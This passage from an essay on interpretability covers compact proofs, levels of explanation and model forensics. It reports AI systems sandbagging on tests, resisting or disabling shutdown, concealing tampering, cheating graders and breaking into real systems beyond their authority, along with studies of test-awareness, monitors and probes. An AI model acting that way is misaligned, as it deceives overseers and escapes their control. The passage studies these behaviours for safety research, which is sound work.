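Tests on new inputs can cover only some of the possible inputs. We can get a guarantee for all of them by running the model on every one, but this takes a huge amount of computation and requires no understanding of the model. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, reasoned that someone who understands a network should be able to prove its accuracy with much less computation.

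Researchers trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. These networks pay more attention to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so 50 gets roughly 480 times as much attention as 45.

Checking a network on every input means running it on about 17 million sequences. A shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. If replacing the smaller numbers in a sequence with copies of just one of them never makes the network wrong, whichever one we choose, then a mixture of them can't make it wrong either. This leaves far fewer sequences to check. Still shorter proofs use the fact that attention depends mainly on a number's size. These are approximate averages over the 151 networks:

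| What the proof uses | Calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing but the network's outputs on every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| How the network's parts combine | 34 million | 95.3% |
| The attention pattern as well | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a fact about which quantities vary most | 2 million | 34.9% |

The networks' actual accuracy is about 99.9 per cent, and the lower figures are how much of it each proof could guarantee. A proof must assume the worst about everything it leaves out, which amounts to ablating the unexplained parts by replacing them with whatever would reduce accuracy most. Proofs of similar length gave better guarantees for networks that the explanation described more accurately.

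This strictness is also the method's main problem. Gross and colleagues could closely approximate the attention calculation as a whole, but when they approximated each part separately, the worst possible combination of the small errors was orders of magnitude larger than the real error. This made the guarantee worthless, although nothing had gone wrong in the network. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't accumulate.

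A weak guarantee therefore doesn't show that an explanation is false. We learn more by comparing the guarantees from rival explanations of the same network. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) studied networks that perform group operations, such as modular addition and applying one rearrangement of several objects after another. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe how another team later gave an incompatible explanation of the same kind of network. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) turned the earlier explanations and a new one into proofs, and the new explanation gave better guarantees with shorter proofs.

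Gross and colleagues had to design their proofs by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) shows how, in principle, to build such a proof from a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that uses a single list of features for several layers. With current crosscoders, the proof's guarantee has some value for a single MLP layer but none for a whole model.

Much of the error comes from several features acting on the same neuron. The paper therefore tests crosscoders trained with a penalty for this, using a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. In one layer, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63 per cent of the performance that the full crosscoder recovered with the penalty, and 10 per cent without it. But a stronger penalty also made the full crosscoder imitate the model less accurately, so part of the gain in simplicity came from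 losing accuracy.

### How much detail?

The proofs show how much computation each extra detail takes. With about 2 million calculations, knowing which quantities vary most doubles the guarantee from 35 to 70 per cent. Raising the guarantee from 95 to 99.9 per cent takes about four million times as many calculations and replaces everything the researchers know about the mechanism with a list of outputs, like the printout in section 1.

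Which details an explanation should include depends on the question. "It adds the numbers as angles" is enough to explain how Nanda and colleagues' network handles pairs it has never seen. To predict which frequencies the network needs, we have to know the five values of $k$, which may be different in another network. The parts of the scores outside those frequencies are mostly noise, and the network does better without them, but we might need them to explain a mistake.

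How much a detail complicates an explanation depends on how we measure simplicity. A larger sparse autoencoder may describe each text with fewer active features, which makes it look simpler. But picking one feature from a list of a thousand takes about 10 bits of information, and picking one from a list of a million takes about 20. Counting only active features therefore makes longer lists look better than they are. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that measuring the length of the whole description instead gives researchers a principled way to choose the size of the list, and stops them from splitting features more finely than the gain in accuracy justifies.

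## When does "why" ask about training or motives instead of mechanism?

Nanda and colleagues worked out how their network adds before they worked out how it learned to, and answering the first question did not answer the second. People often want a third kind of answer about a chatbot. Suppose it replies in Russian to a question in English. One engineer may want to know which internal states led to the Russian words, and another what in the training taught the model to do this. The user would probably ask what the chatbot was thinking, and might be satisfied to hear that it had taken them for a Russian speaker.

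These answers can all be true, but each needs its own evidence. If one person blames the training data and another says the model inferred that the user was Russian, they may not disagree.

### Cash registers and warblers

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation in *Vision* (1982), using a cash register as an example. At the computational level, we describe what the machine computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The register adds prices because the bill shouldn't depend on the order in which the cashier enters the items. At the algorithmic level, we describe its procedure, such as adding the last digits first and carrying. At the implementational level, we describe the gears or chips that carry out the procedure. The Clock and the Pizza in section 9 are different algorithms for the same task, so they differ only below the computational level.

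Marr's levels describe a system as it is now, whereas the biologist Ernst Mayr also wanted to include its history. In 1961 he asked why a warbler at his summer home in New Hampshire had started flying south on the night of 25 August. The shorter days had made it ready to migrate, and a mass of cold air prompted it to leave. Mayr called these proximate causes. The ultimate causes were in the species' evolutionary history. Warblers eat insects, so those that stayed for the winter starved, and the survivors passed on genes that make warblers migrate.

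Explaining a language model's behaviour by its training is different from explaining it by the model's motives. Training shapes a model roughly as evolution shaped the warbler, which leaves in time to avoid starving but doesn't need to know anything about winter. Similarly, "The model flattered the user because training had rewarded flattery" can be true of a model that has no representation of reward. "It flattered the user in order to be rewarded" is a claim about the model's present aims, so it needs different evidence.

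### Why Claude answered in Russian

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read NLA descriptions (section 4) of the model's activations in five such conversations. The descriptions mentioned the answer's language well before the model began writing in it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

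Although one prompt contained the word "vodka", that word doesn't seem to be why the model answered in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian before the word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne". The model seemed to give too much weight to subtle signs that the user's first language wasn't English.

This led the researchers to suspect that someone had translated prompts in the training data into English but left the responses in the original language. A model trained on such data could predict the language of a response only by guessing where the writer came from. The researchers later found training data of this kind.

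The training explanation shows why the model was sensitive to the user's first language at all, which a description of the mechanism would not. It also identifies what the developers need to repair. But it doesn't explain why the model produced Russian rather than Korean for a particular prompt, since the faulty data included several languages. To explain that, we need to know which cues in the prompt the model responded to.

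Finding the suspect data is good evidence, especially as the researchers had predicted what it would look like. A stronger test is to change the data and train again. Goodfire did this with OLMo 2, a family of models with released versions from several stages of training. Some harmful behaviour appeared during a stage that trains the model on pairs of responses, one marked as better. Goodfire ranked the pairs by how much they seemed to contribute to the behaviour, then either removed the top 30,000 or swapped which response in each was marked as better. They repeated the stage from the same starting point and compared how often the new model and one retrained on the original data gave harmful responses to 120 new prompts. Changing the data is an intervention in Woodward's sense, applied to the training instead of the trained model.

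### Does a mechanism make sense without its history?

Naomi Saphra, a machine learning researcher, makes a stronger claim for studying training. In *Interpretability Creationism* (2023), she compares people who explain a trained model without looking at its training to naturalists who explained animals without evolution. Someone who ignores training can easily invent a purpose for a part that has none and is just left over from an earlier stage of it.

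Many image classifiers, for example, contain neurons that respond mainly to one class of image, such as dogs. Researchers can often remove these neurons without making the network less accurate, even though they appear to help it recognise that class. Omkar Ranadive and colleagues found in 2023 that such neurons appear in the first few passes through the training data and then become much less common. Preventing them from forming early in training damaged the final network, while suppressing them later made little difference. The neurons that remain seem to be left over from a stage when the network needed them.

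This supports a weaker claim than Saphra's. Ablation alone showed that the finished network could work without the neurons, and the training history was needed only to explain why they were there. Nanda and colleagues also needed only the finished network to work out how it adds. So we can often explain how a mechanism works without its history, but we may need the history to explain why the model has that mechanism or why it contains a seemingly useless part.

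In *How a model got its weights*, Trott argues more modestly that watching a process over time can reveal that one change always comes before another. If a model always acquires one ability before a second, the first can't depend on the second, and a single snapshot of the finished model wouldn't show this. Trott doesn't think this approach solves every problem, and the order of two changes doesn't prove that the earlier one caused the later one.

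### Failures that follow from the training task

We can sometimes predict a model's mistakes from the task it was trained on. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a system trained to predict the next word on the internet should do better when the task is common and when the input and the right answer are probable text. They expected this to hold even for tasks where probability ought to be irrelevant, such as decoding a simple cipher.

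Suppose a model has partly decoded a message $x$ and is choosing between sentence $A$, which is correct, and sentence $B$. The message fits $A$ twice as well, but $B$ is ten times as common in ordinary text. By Bayes' rule, the odds are

$$\frac{P(B \mid x)}{P(A \mid x)} = \frac{P(x \mid B)}{P(x \mid A)} \cdot \frac{P(B)}{P(A)} = \frac{1}{2} \cdot 10 = 5$$

so the model should prefer the wrong sentence by five to one. If it could decode the message with certainty, the second factor would make no difference.

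GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51 per cent of the time when the answer was a probable sequence of words, and 13 per cent when it was an improbable one. The model's training to predict the next word explains this gap at what Marr called the computational level. This explanation predicted the pattern of errors without identifying any attention heads, but it doesn't explain how the model decodes the cipher.

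Later training has reduced the effect since GPT-4. In a 2024 follow-up, McCoy and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1, which was trained to reason before answering. It did much better than earlier models on rare versions of common tasks, but it still did somewhat better when the answer was probable than when it was improbable.

We can also use the training task to predict what a model will represent. Suppose a sequence of heads and tails comes from a bent coin. To predict the next toss, we need only the number of heads and tails so far, not their order. A summary that is as useful for prediction as the whole sequence is called a predictive sufficient statistic. *What Should Embeddings Embed?* (2025) argues that a language model's internal states correspond to summaries of this kind, and uses probes to look for them. Finding a summary with a probe wouldn't show that the model uses it (see section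 3), but the training task gives us at least a reason to expect that it does.

Developers train current models to do more than predict the next word. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, two later training processes compounded each other in April 2026 and made GPT models mention goblins strangely often. CSET also describes a leaked system prompt that told a model never to talk about goblins. The training explains why a model brings up goblins, while a prompt like this could explain why it doesn't in a particular conversation. Anyone who studied only conversations with the prompt would miss the tendency that training produced.

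### Investigating a motive

Suppose a company catches its coding agent adding a bug to the program that monitors the agent. The agent may be trying to escape oversight, or it may have made a mistake. The faulty code is evidence for both explanations, but the company needs to respond very differently to each. Researchers use the term "model forensics" for the work of finding out which one is true.

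In 2026 Aditya and Gerson practised on less serious cases. Their method has four steps:

1. Run a control to check that the behaviour is a response to the situation and not an accident of the test.
2. Read the model's written reasoning in many runs.
3. List the motives that could explain the behaviour.
4. Edit the prompt or the files so that one motive no longer applies, run the model many more times, and compare how often the behaviour occurs.

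The last step resembles CHIVE (section 8), but here the researchers choose edits to test motives. They treat the written reasoning as a source of hypotheses, since it may leave out the real cause. *Model Incrimination* (2026) uses a similar approach in six test environments. It relies on agreement between independent experiments because nobody knows the model's true motive.

In one of Aditya and Gerson's cases, Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, had to improve an email asking investors for money. One of the company's files revealed that its main client used its drones to track an ethnic minority in Myanmar. In 65 per cent of runs, Kimi added a warning about this to the email, which the researchers counted as whistleblowing. They then changed the scenario:

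| Change | Whistleblowing |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| The file contains nothing worrying | 0% |
| The ethical content is removed | 35% |
| Investors face no financial risk | 54% |
| The prompt no longer mentions an automated workflow | 51% |
| The warning would probably destroy the company | 57% |
| The country is Sweden | 59% |
| Several motives are removed together | about 3% |

Ethical concern seems to be the largest single cause, but it clearly isn't the only one, and the causes interact. Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden made little difference by itself, but it reduced whistleblowing from 19 to 3 per cent once the researchers had removed several other reasons to speak up, including a cue that the company was misleading investors. Testing each motive separately would have suggested that the country didn't matter, just as removing one attention head at a time could miss a backup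 (section 5).

The recipient mattered even more. Kimi blew the whistle in 88 per cent of emails to the board and 65 per cent of those to investors, but only 29 per cent to a reporter, 23 per cent to a regulator and 11 per cent to landlords. Aditya and Gerson conclude that its main motive was to protect people about to make a financial decision. The numbers fit that conclusion, but changing the recipient also changes the purpose of the email. A warning about surveillance would be out of place in an email to a landlord, whatever the writer's motives.

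Kimi's account of its edits depended on how the researchers asked. When it had to justify the edits, it cited investor protection every time, legal compliance 97 per cent of the time and ethics 84 per cent. When it had to rank its motives, it most often put human rights first, which fits the experiments better.

None of these edits explains why DeepSeek V3.2 never blew the whistle in the same situation. The prompts were the same, so the difference must come from the models, and presumably from their training.

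In another case, DeepSeek R1 found a note from an earlier copy of itself, which had made a test too easy in order to prevent the model's use in autonomous weapons. When asked whether it had noticed anything suspicious, R1 concealed the tampering in 46.9 per cent of runs. The rate fell to 7.4 per cent when the note came from a human whistleblower. R1 expressed doubts about the note at a similar rate in both versions, so greater trust in its earlier copy probably doesn't explain the difference. Its reasoning often included remarks such as "we are the same model", and repeatedly replacing sentences about the earlier copy reduced the concealment rate to 33 per cent.

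So R1 seems to have acted to stay consistent with itself. But the effect shrank considerably when the researchers deleted the sentence "I hope you understand why I did this" from the note. The behaviour may be a habit triggered by this kind of appeal rather than a settled goal.

### Was the model confused?

Some models deliberately do badly on tests, a behaviour researchers call sandbagging. In one test, adapted from earlier work, a model has to answer easy arithmetic questions. The model is told in a file that if it scores above 50 per cent, the developers won't deploy it and will remove its knowledge of arithmetic. A model that fails on purpose might be trying to preserve itself.

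DeepSeek R1 sandbagged in 60.5 per cent of runs, but its reasoning often expressed doubt about whether the user wanted it to fail. Aditya and Gerson therefore made the user's intentions clearer. They removed a sentence about finding out whether the model could be deployed, and marked the passage about consequences as for developers only. In a separate version, they moved that passage to a record of changes, with a note that the developers had not wanted the model to see it. Neither version told the model to do its best. With these changes, sandbagging fell to 4.2 per cent for R1 and from 31.6 per cent to zero for OpenAI's o3. Aditya and Gerson concluded that confusion explained nearly all of the sandbagging.

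Bronson Schoen, whose team had studied o3 in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), disagreed about o3. The team had tried many combinations of prompts and consequences. With several prompts that didn't mention deployment, o3 still sandbagged when a high score would prevent its deployment or make it lose some of its abilities, but not when the consequences were unrelated to either. Confusion caused by the deployment sentence can't explain this pattern. Schoen also argued that researchers can almost always find some edit that makes bad behaviour disappear, and shouldn't then conclude that the model was innocent.

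Aditya and Gerson chose their edits using R1 and applied them to o3 unchanged, so they didn't search for edits that would clear o3. But they conceded that they had stated their conclusion about o3 too strongly. They also had less evidence for it because they couldn't read o3's full reasoning.

Even a drop to zero doesn't show that confusion was the whole cause. Suppose o3 sandbags only when it both prefers to be deployed and can interpret the instructions as permission to fail. Clear instructions would then eliminate the sandbagging, even though the preference was also a cause. To test for the preference, researchers have to keep the instructions equally unclear and change only the consequences, which is closer to what Schoen's team did. The evidence for confusion is therefore good for R1, but o3 probably also had some tendency to avoid those consequences.

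Worrying behaviour often has an innocent explanation. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a model that deletes important material because its instructions conflict. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) measured how 12 features of a situation affect unauthorised behaviour. Six were strategic, meaning roughly that they should matter to a model pursuing an aim, and six were not. Across 23 models and 11 test environments, the two groups explained about the same amount of this behaviour. An investigator therefore has little reason to start by assuming either scheming or confusion.

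### Motives in the 2026 break-ins

In the summer of 2026, several companies disclosed that their models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Investigators wanted to know what the models were trying to do, and they had very different evidence.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research investigated and concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). According to Greenblatt, the agents had a way to cheat on every task within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept their cheats. This is good evidence against the simpler explanation that they only wanted the answers, since they could have stopped much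 sooner.

However, the evidence came mostly from what the agents had written. The investigators couldn't run the main model involved, so they couldn't test whether it would act differently in another situation. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined were spoofed. OpenAI had also asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The finding is therefore a reasonable interpretation of what the agents were doing that week, but we can't infer from it what they would have done if the scoring had been different.

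Anthropic first described its own incidents in July 2026, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organisations. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, and they often wrote that everything they found was simulated. Anthropic took these statements at face value and concluded that the models had attacked real targets by mistake.

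In September, Anthropic withdrew that conclusion in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), writing that it should not have inferred Claude's beliefs only from what Claude said. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to complete a task. It found no sign of goals beyond the assigned tasks.

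The case that worried Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5. The researchers showed each piece of evidence from the incident to a fresh copy of the model, which judged 79 per cent of the items likely to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised only about 1 per cent as real. This comparison probably exaggerates the bias. The fresh copies had to give a verdict on every item, and they hadn't seen the prompt saying there was no internet access, which had given the original model a legitimate reason to expect a simulation.

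The editing experiments are stronger evidence. The researchers returned to a point just before the model committed to a harmful plan and added signs that its surroundings were real. The model then acknowledged that they might be real in about 88 per cent of runs, up from about 11 per cent, but it took actions outside the test just as often as before, in about 45 per cent of runs. If the model had acted only because it thought nothing was real, the added signs should have made it act less often.

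The model stopped carrying out the plan by its original route only when it was told explicitly that the system was on the public internet, and even then, in 22 per cent of runs, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. So whether its targets were real made some difference to what it did. A reminder to stay within the task made it stop 90 per cent of the time when the reminder was the last thing it read, but only 40 per cent of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. Apparently, the model continued partly because it had already started.

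Similar actions had a different cause in Claude Opus 4.7. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the test allowed the attack. When the researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. A mistaken belief about permission therefore explains more of Opus 4.7's behaviour than of Mythos 5's.

Anthropic also looked for a cause in training and found no single one. Biased reasoning appeared during reinforcement learning but didn't become more common as it continued, and adding more alignment training made biased reasoning rarer. For now, the company can describe the tendency that led to the incident much better than it can explain how the model acquired it.

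The assessment's methods differ in how much they rely on the model's honesty. Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience with them. Yet Mythos 5 was twice as likely to acknowledge possible harm when the researchers told it its answer was private, and trusting the written reasoning had led to the mistake in July. The edited transcripts deserve more weight as evidence of motive, even though the edits can't perfectly reproduce the original situation.

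### Do beliefs and goals explain anything?

Some people doubt that words such as "wanted" and "believed" belong in an explanation of a language model. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that a system has beliefs and goals if treating it as having them reliably predicts what it will do. He called treating a system this way the intentional stance. Someone playing against a chess computer can predict that it will protect its queen by assuming that it wants to win, without knowing anything about its program or chips.

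Dennett thought this was more than a convenient way of talking. He imagined Martians who could predict a stockbroker's every movement from physics, much as the clerk in section 1 could predict a model's outputs. They would foresee exactly how the broker's fingers moved while dialling to order 500 shares. But if they didn't notice that the broker could have placed the same order with quite different movements, and that the market would have reacted the same way, Dennett thought they would have missed a real pattern.

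Ned Block objected in 1981 that intelligent behaviour isn't enough to make something intelligent. He described a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. It would be as easy to predict as an intelligent person, but nobody who knew how it worked would call it intelligent. John Searle argued that we attribute beliefs to many machines only in an "as if" sense, as when we say that a thermostat thinks the room is cold. If Block is right, we can't establish what a model believes without knowing something about how it produces its answers.

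In practice, motives are also too easy to supply afterwards. *What a tiny arithmetic transformer taught me* (2026) discusses an agent in the Hugging Face incident that noted its action might be unauthorised and then continued. We could say it cared more about succeeding than about staying within its limits. If it had stopped, we could have said it understood and respected those limits. Since we could find a motive to fit either outcome, neither motive explains much, as with the "say Austin" feature in section 2.

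A motive explains more when it predicts something new. *Model Incrimination* concludes that Kimi K2 Thinking takes shortcuts because it tends to avoid effort. In one task, the model had to correct many existing errors before it could submit its work, and it sometimes found a way round them. If it was avoiding effort, it should do so less often when there were fewer errors to correct, and it did. Knowing the motive therefore lets us predict how the model will respond to a longer or shorter job. This meets Dennett's standard and tells us more than saying that the model took a shortcut.

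By the same standard, "Mythos 5 believed it was in a simulation" is a poor explanation. It predicts that the model would act less often as evidence against a simulation grew, but the rate hardly changed until that evidence was explicit. "It would continue unless someone made the danger undeniable" predicts the results better, although it is less like an ordinary human belief.

There may also be no single motive to find. In another of Aditya and Gerson's tests, Kimi K2 Thinking could solve a guessing problem honestly or read the answer from a file, and it cheated in 76.8 per cent of runs. When they asked it afterwards whether its own cheating was legitimate, it answered yes about 80 per cent of the time, but it never did so when they described the same conduct as someone else's. It cheated in 65 per cent of runs when its reasoning began with one paragraph and in 38 per cent when it began with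 another. "It thought cheating was allowed" may therefore be true of some runs and not others, which makes it a poor description of the model's general character.

*What a tiny arithmetic transformer taught me* suggests how to test the claim that an agent knew it was exceeding its authority. Researchers would look for an internal state that represents the limit, check whether its strength predicts when the agent stops, and see whether this holds with different wording and in other tasks. They would then change the state to see whether the agent became more or less likely to cross the limit. These tests could distinguish an agent that represents the limit and overrides it from one that writes "unauthorised" without the limit having much effect on what it does next, even though their transcripts might look the same.

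## Is explanation needed if a model can be steered and monitored?

If an agent keeps exceeding its authority, its developers might be able to stop it without learning whether it represents the limit on that authority at all. They could train a probe to detect when the agent is about to cross the limit, or add a direction to its activations that makes it hold back. If both methods worked reliably, an explanation might seem unnecessary.

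### A useful result from partial understanding

Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour such as blackmail and measured a rate of 0 per cent. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and behaved well in them. Researchers then computed the difference between its activations on a prompt about being tested and on a prompt about talking to a real user. When they subtracted this difference from the model's activations as it ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent.

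Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why the company's interpretability team gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Sparse autoencoders still made large errors, and self-repair made the effects of interventions hard to interpret. Much of the behaviour that now matters also involves long reasoning, random sampling and tool use. The team suspects that networks contain some clear structure and a long tail of messy rules of thumb, and it is willing to leave much of that tail unexplained. It thinks most additional researchers would achieve more by working on practical problems, though it still wants some people to continue reverse-engineering.

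The team measures its progress with proxy tasks, which are tasks on today's models that stand in for a goal nobody can test yet. For example, researchers who want future models to behave the same way in tests as in real use can try to remove the difference between the two in a current model. Some proxy tasks directly test understanding, such as finding a small change to a prompt that stops a model from acting deceptively. So the team still looks for explanations, though it no longer tries to find complete mechanisms.

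In one of the team's investigations, Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through a list of maths problems when a message warned that asking for the next problem would shut it down. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused, since it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. Once the prompt included an instruction that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, and the team saw no need to examine its activations. Researchers at Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with this instruction, so the explanation may not hold for other models.

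To know what the 8 per cent in the Sonnet result measures, we also need to explain why subtracting the direction had the effect it did. The figure may be how often the model misbehaves when it doesn't suspect a test, or subtracting the direction may itself have made the model behave worse. Google DeepMind mentions the second possibility but thinks it unlikely. Several other directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it blackmail anyone.

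### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and in March 2025 they reported how well these worked on a practical task, detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. They expected that a probe using only a few readable features would ignore accidental patterns in its training data and so work better on unfamiliar prompts. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with new jailbreaks. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters.

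An ordinary linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. No single autoencoder feature could fit the training data. Combinations of about 20 features could, and they did well on new prompts of the same kind, but they did worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar ones. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes did slightly worse on an autoencoder's reconstruction than on the original activation, which suggests that the reconstruction had lost relevant information.

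The autoencoders did help in another way. One feature that separated harmful from harmless prompts turned out to respond to question marks, which worked because only the harmless prompts contained questions. The researchers corrected such flaws before training the final probes, so the autoencoder contributed to the linear probe's success.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a broader comparison on 113 datasets to test whether adding autoencoder probes to five ordinary probing methods would improve performance. For each dataset, they chose the method that did best on validation data and measured its performance on separate test data. They chose an autoencoder probe for 14 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Adding autoencoder probes also produced no average gain when examples were few, classes were unequal or labels were wrong.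 They could also find flaws in datasets with simpler methods.

These comparisons test sparse autoencoders as detectors, and a good detector may explain nothing (section 3). A result from Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) is more worrying for anyone who hopes to explain models with the features that sparse autoencoders find. They tested four leading designs on artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of the designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features, while accounting for about 71 per cent of the variance.

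*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) concludes that sparse autoencoders are good at proposing causes nobody had thought of, but perform worse than probes and steering when researchers already know which concept they are looking for. The forecasting tests in section 8 suggest that sparse autoencoders are less useful for judging whether a proposed cause is correct.

Proxy tasks may also discourage researchers from trying to understand models. Yogesh (2026), in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, argues that researchers will drop a method that reveals something real about a model if a cruder method does better on a safety task. This criticism is fair for the harmful-request task, where any accurate detector scores well, but it applies less to tasks such as finding a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model.

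### The case for full mechanisms

Leo Gao, whose team trained the weight-sparse models in section 6, made the opposing case in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), published a few days after Google DeepMind's. He expects a full account of a model's mechanisms to help researchers as a debugger helps programmers. Programmers often look for a bug by printing a few values at a time, which can take many attempts. With a debugger, they can inspect the running program and may quickly find several wrong assumptions. Gao expects a full account to help especially with questions that behaviour alone can hardly settle, such as whether a model is scheming.

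Understanding why a safety method works should also give some warning before it fails. People sometimes fix software by changing settings until the problem goes away, but then they don't know what might bring it back. Gao thinks future AI may be very different from current models, so it is very important to know which changes would break a method.

Gao accepts that full understanding may be impossible but argues that researchers can measure progress towards it. In one test, researchers replace a feature's real activations with those predicted from its written explanation, then check whether the model still performs as well. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests, so researchers have to begin with easier ones. Gao takes the zero scores to mean there is plenty of room for progress, though they also show how far away the goal is.

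One reader of Gao's essay objected that answering even one question perfectly requires ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the network that could change the answer. The reader saw little reason to call the work ambitious rather than pragmatic if researchers settle for a good but incomplete argument. Another reader defended the ambition, arguing that a warning sign becomes less useful once developers act on it, because a model may learn to hide it. Something like this happened when Google accidentally penalised a model's written reasoning (section 8). Developers who understood the cause of a problem could correct it directly. But Barez and colleagues point out that capable models might also learn to compute in ways that resist analysis.

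### Could the mechanism be too complicated?

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, doubt that an advanced model has a short explanation. Its weights take up terabytes, about a billion times the size of a paragraph. They argue that if a paragraph could capture what the model does, a far smaller model could probably have done the same job. A summary would also leave out unusual cases, where many of the dangers are. They think researchers should study patterns across many neurons and use them to control models, much as meteorologists forecast the weather without following every molecule.

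This is a strong argument against a short explanation of everything a model does, but we usually want to explain something much narrower. "It had identified Texas" is a short answer to why a model wrote "Austin" rather than "Sacramento", and it can be right however large the model is. The argument is stronger when we want to explain a whole ability. In the models that Nikankin and colleagues studied, even arithmetic depended on thousands of neurons that implemented many small rules.

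Larger patterns in a model can also explain its behaviour, just as a peg's width explains why it won't fit through a hole. Explanations based on these patterns can miss unusual cases too. Barez and colleagues report that steering directions often work less well on tasks unlike those used to find them.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also describe the returns from a decade of interpretability research as "roughly nonexistent". *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives several counterexamples. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new method for inspecting image classifiers to find a classifier that outperformed existing models. The discovery of induction heads later helped researchers design better language models. Partial understanding has therefore been useful, although these cases don't show that full understanding is achievable.

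### Why should success carry over?

Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when it writes that it is about to lie. If every lie in the test comes with such an admission, this detector will score as well as one that detects deception itself. But it will miss a model that lies without writing down its intention.

Joshi and colleagues argue that this problem affects the whole pragmatic approach. Success on a proxy task supports a conclusion about the real goal only if it rules out explanations on which the method would pass the proxy but fail at the goal. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the question, and the autoencoder probes that did badly on unfamiliar data. On this view, we need some idea of why a method works, though not necessarily a complete mechanism, before we can expect it to work elsewhere.

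But people have often relied on things they couldn't explain. Doctors gave patients aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane showed, in 1971, how it reduces pain and inflammation. They could expect it to help the next patient because it had helped so many similar ones. A company can trust a probe that detects harmful requests for the same reason, as long as new requests resemble the old ones and someone keeps checking the results.

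Around 1980, studies also linked aspirin to Reye's syndrome, a rare but serious illness in children recovering from viral infections. Neither decades of use nor Vane's discovery of how aspirin works had made the danger obvious. Researchers found the link by comparing children who had the illness with others who didn't. An explanation of why a treatment works may therefore not reveal its side effects.

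Joshi and colleagues' argument is too strong if it applies to every reliable tool. It is much more convincing when past cases are a poor guide to new ones, as with a new kind of model or an attacker looking for untested inputs. It also matters when nobody would notice a failure. Barez and colleagues point out that a steering direction produces no error message when it stops working.

### What is the explanation for?

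A monitor needs little more than predictive power, but debugging needs causal adequacy, because a repair based on the wrong cause will probably fail. Lee and colleagues describe a model that assessed arthritis from knee X-rays using concepts chosen by medical experts. Its predictions improved when experts corrected its mistakes about those concepts. How precisely we must identify a cause depends on the repair. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering may only require finding a group of directions that together carry a concept, while editing a single fact requires separating that fact from everything stored with it.

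Assurance about rare behaviour is harder. If a model fails with probability $p$ on each use, the chance that it passes $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 tests without a failure, we can't confidently rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000, which would mean 1,000 failures in a million uses. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests and in use, which was not true of Sonnet 4.5.

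An explanation could in principle cover the cases nobody tested, but it would have to be very general and rule out any other mechanism that could produce the behaviour. The proofs in section 9 come closest to this, and only for tiny networks. For larger models, Barez and colleagues advise researchers to report that they found no deception circuit among the components they examined, not that the model has none. An explanation of the full mechanism would help most with untested cases, but it is also the kind that current methods are furthest from providing.

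Assigning responsibility usually means explaining a single event, such as the bug in the monitoring program in section 10. The explanation has to rule out innocent confusion, but it doesn't have to apply to other models. Amodei notes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the law can also require an explanation of a decision. If a bank's model refuses someone a loan, they need an explanation that gives the real reason and answers their question.

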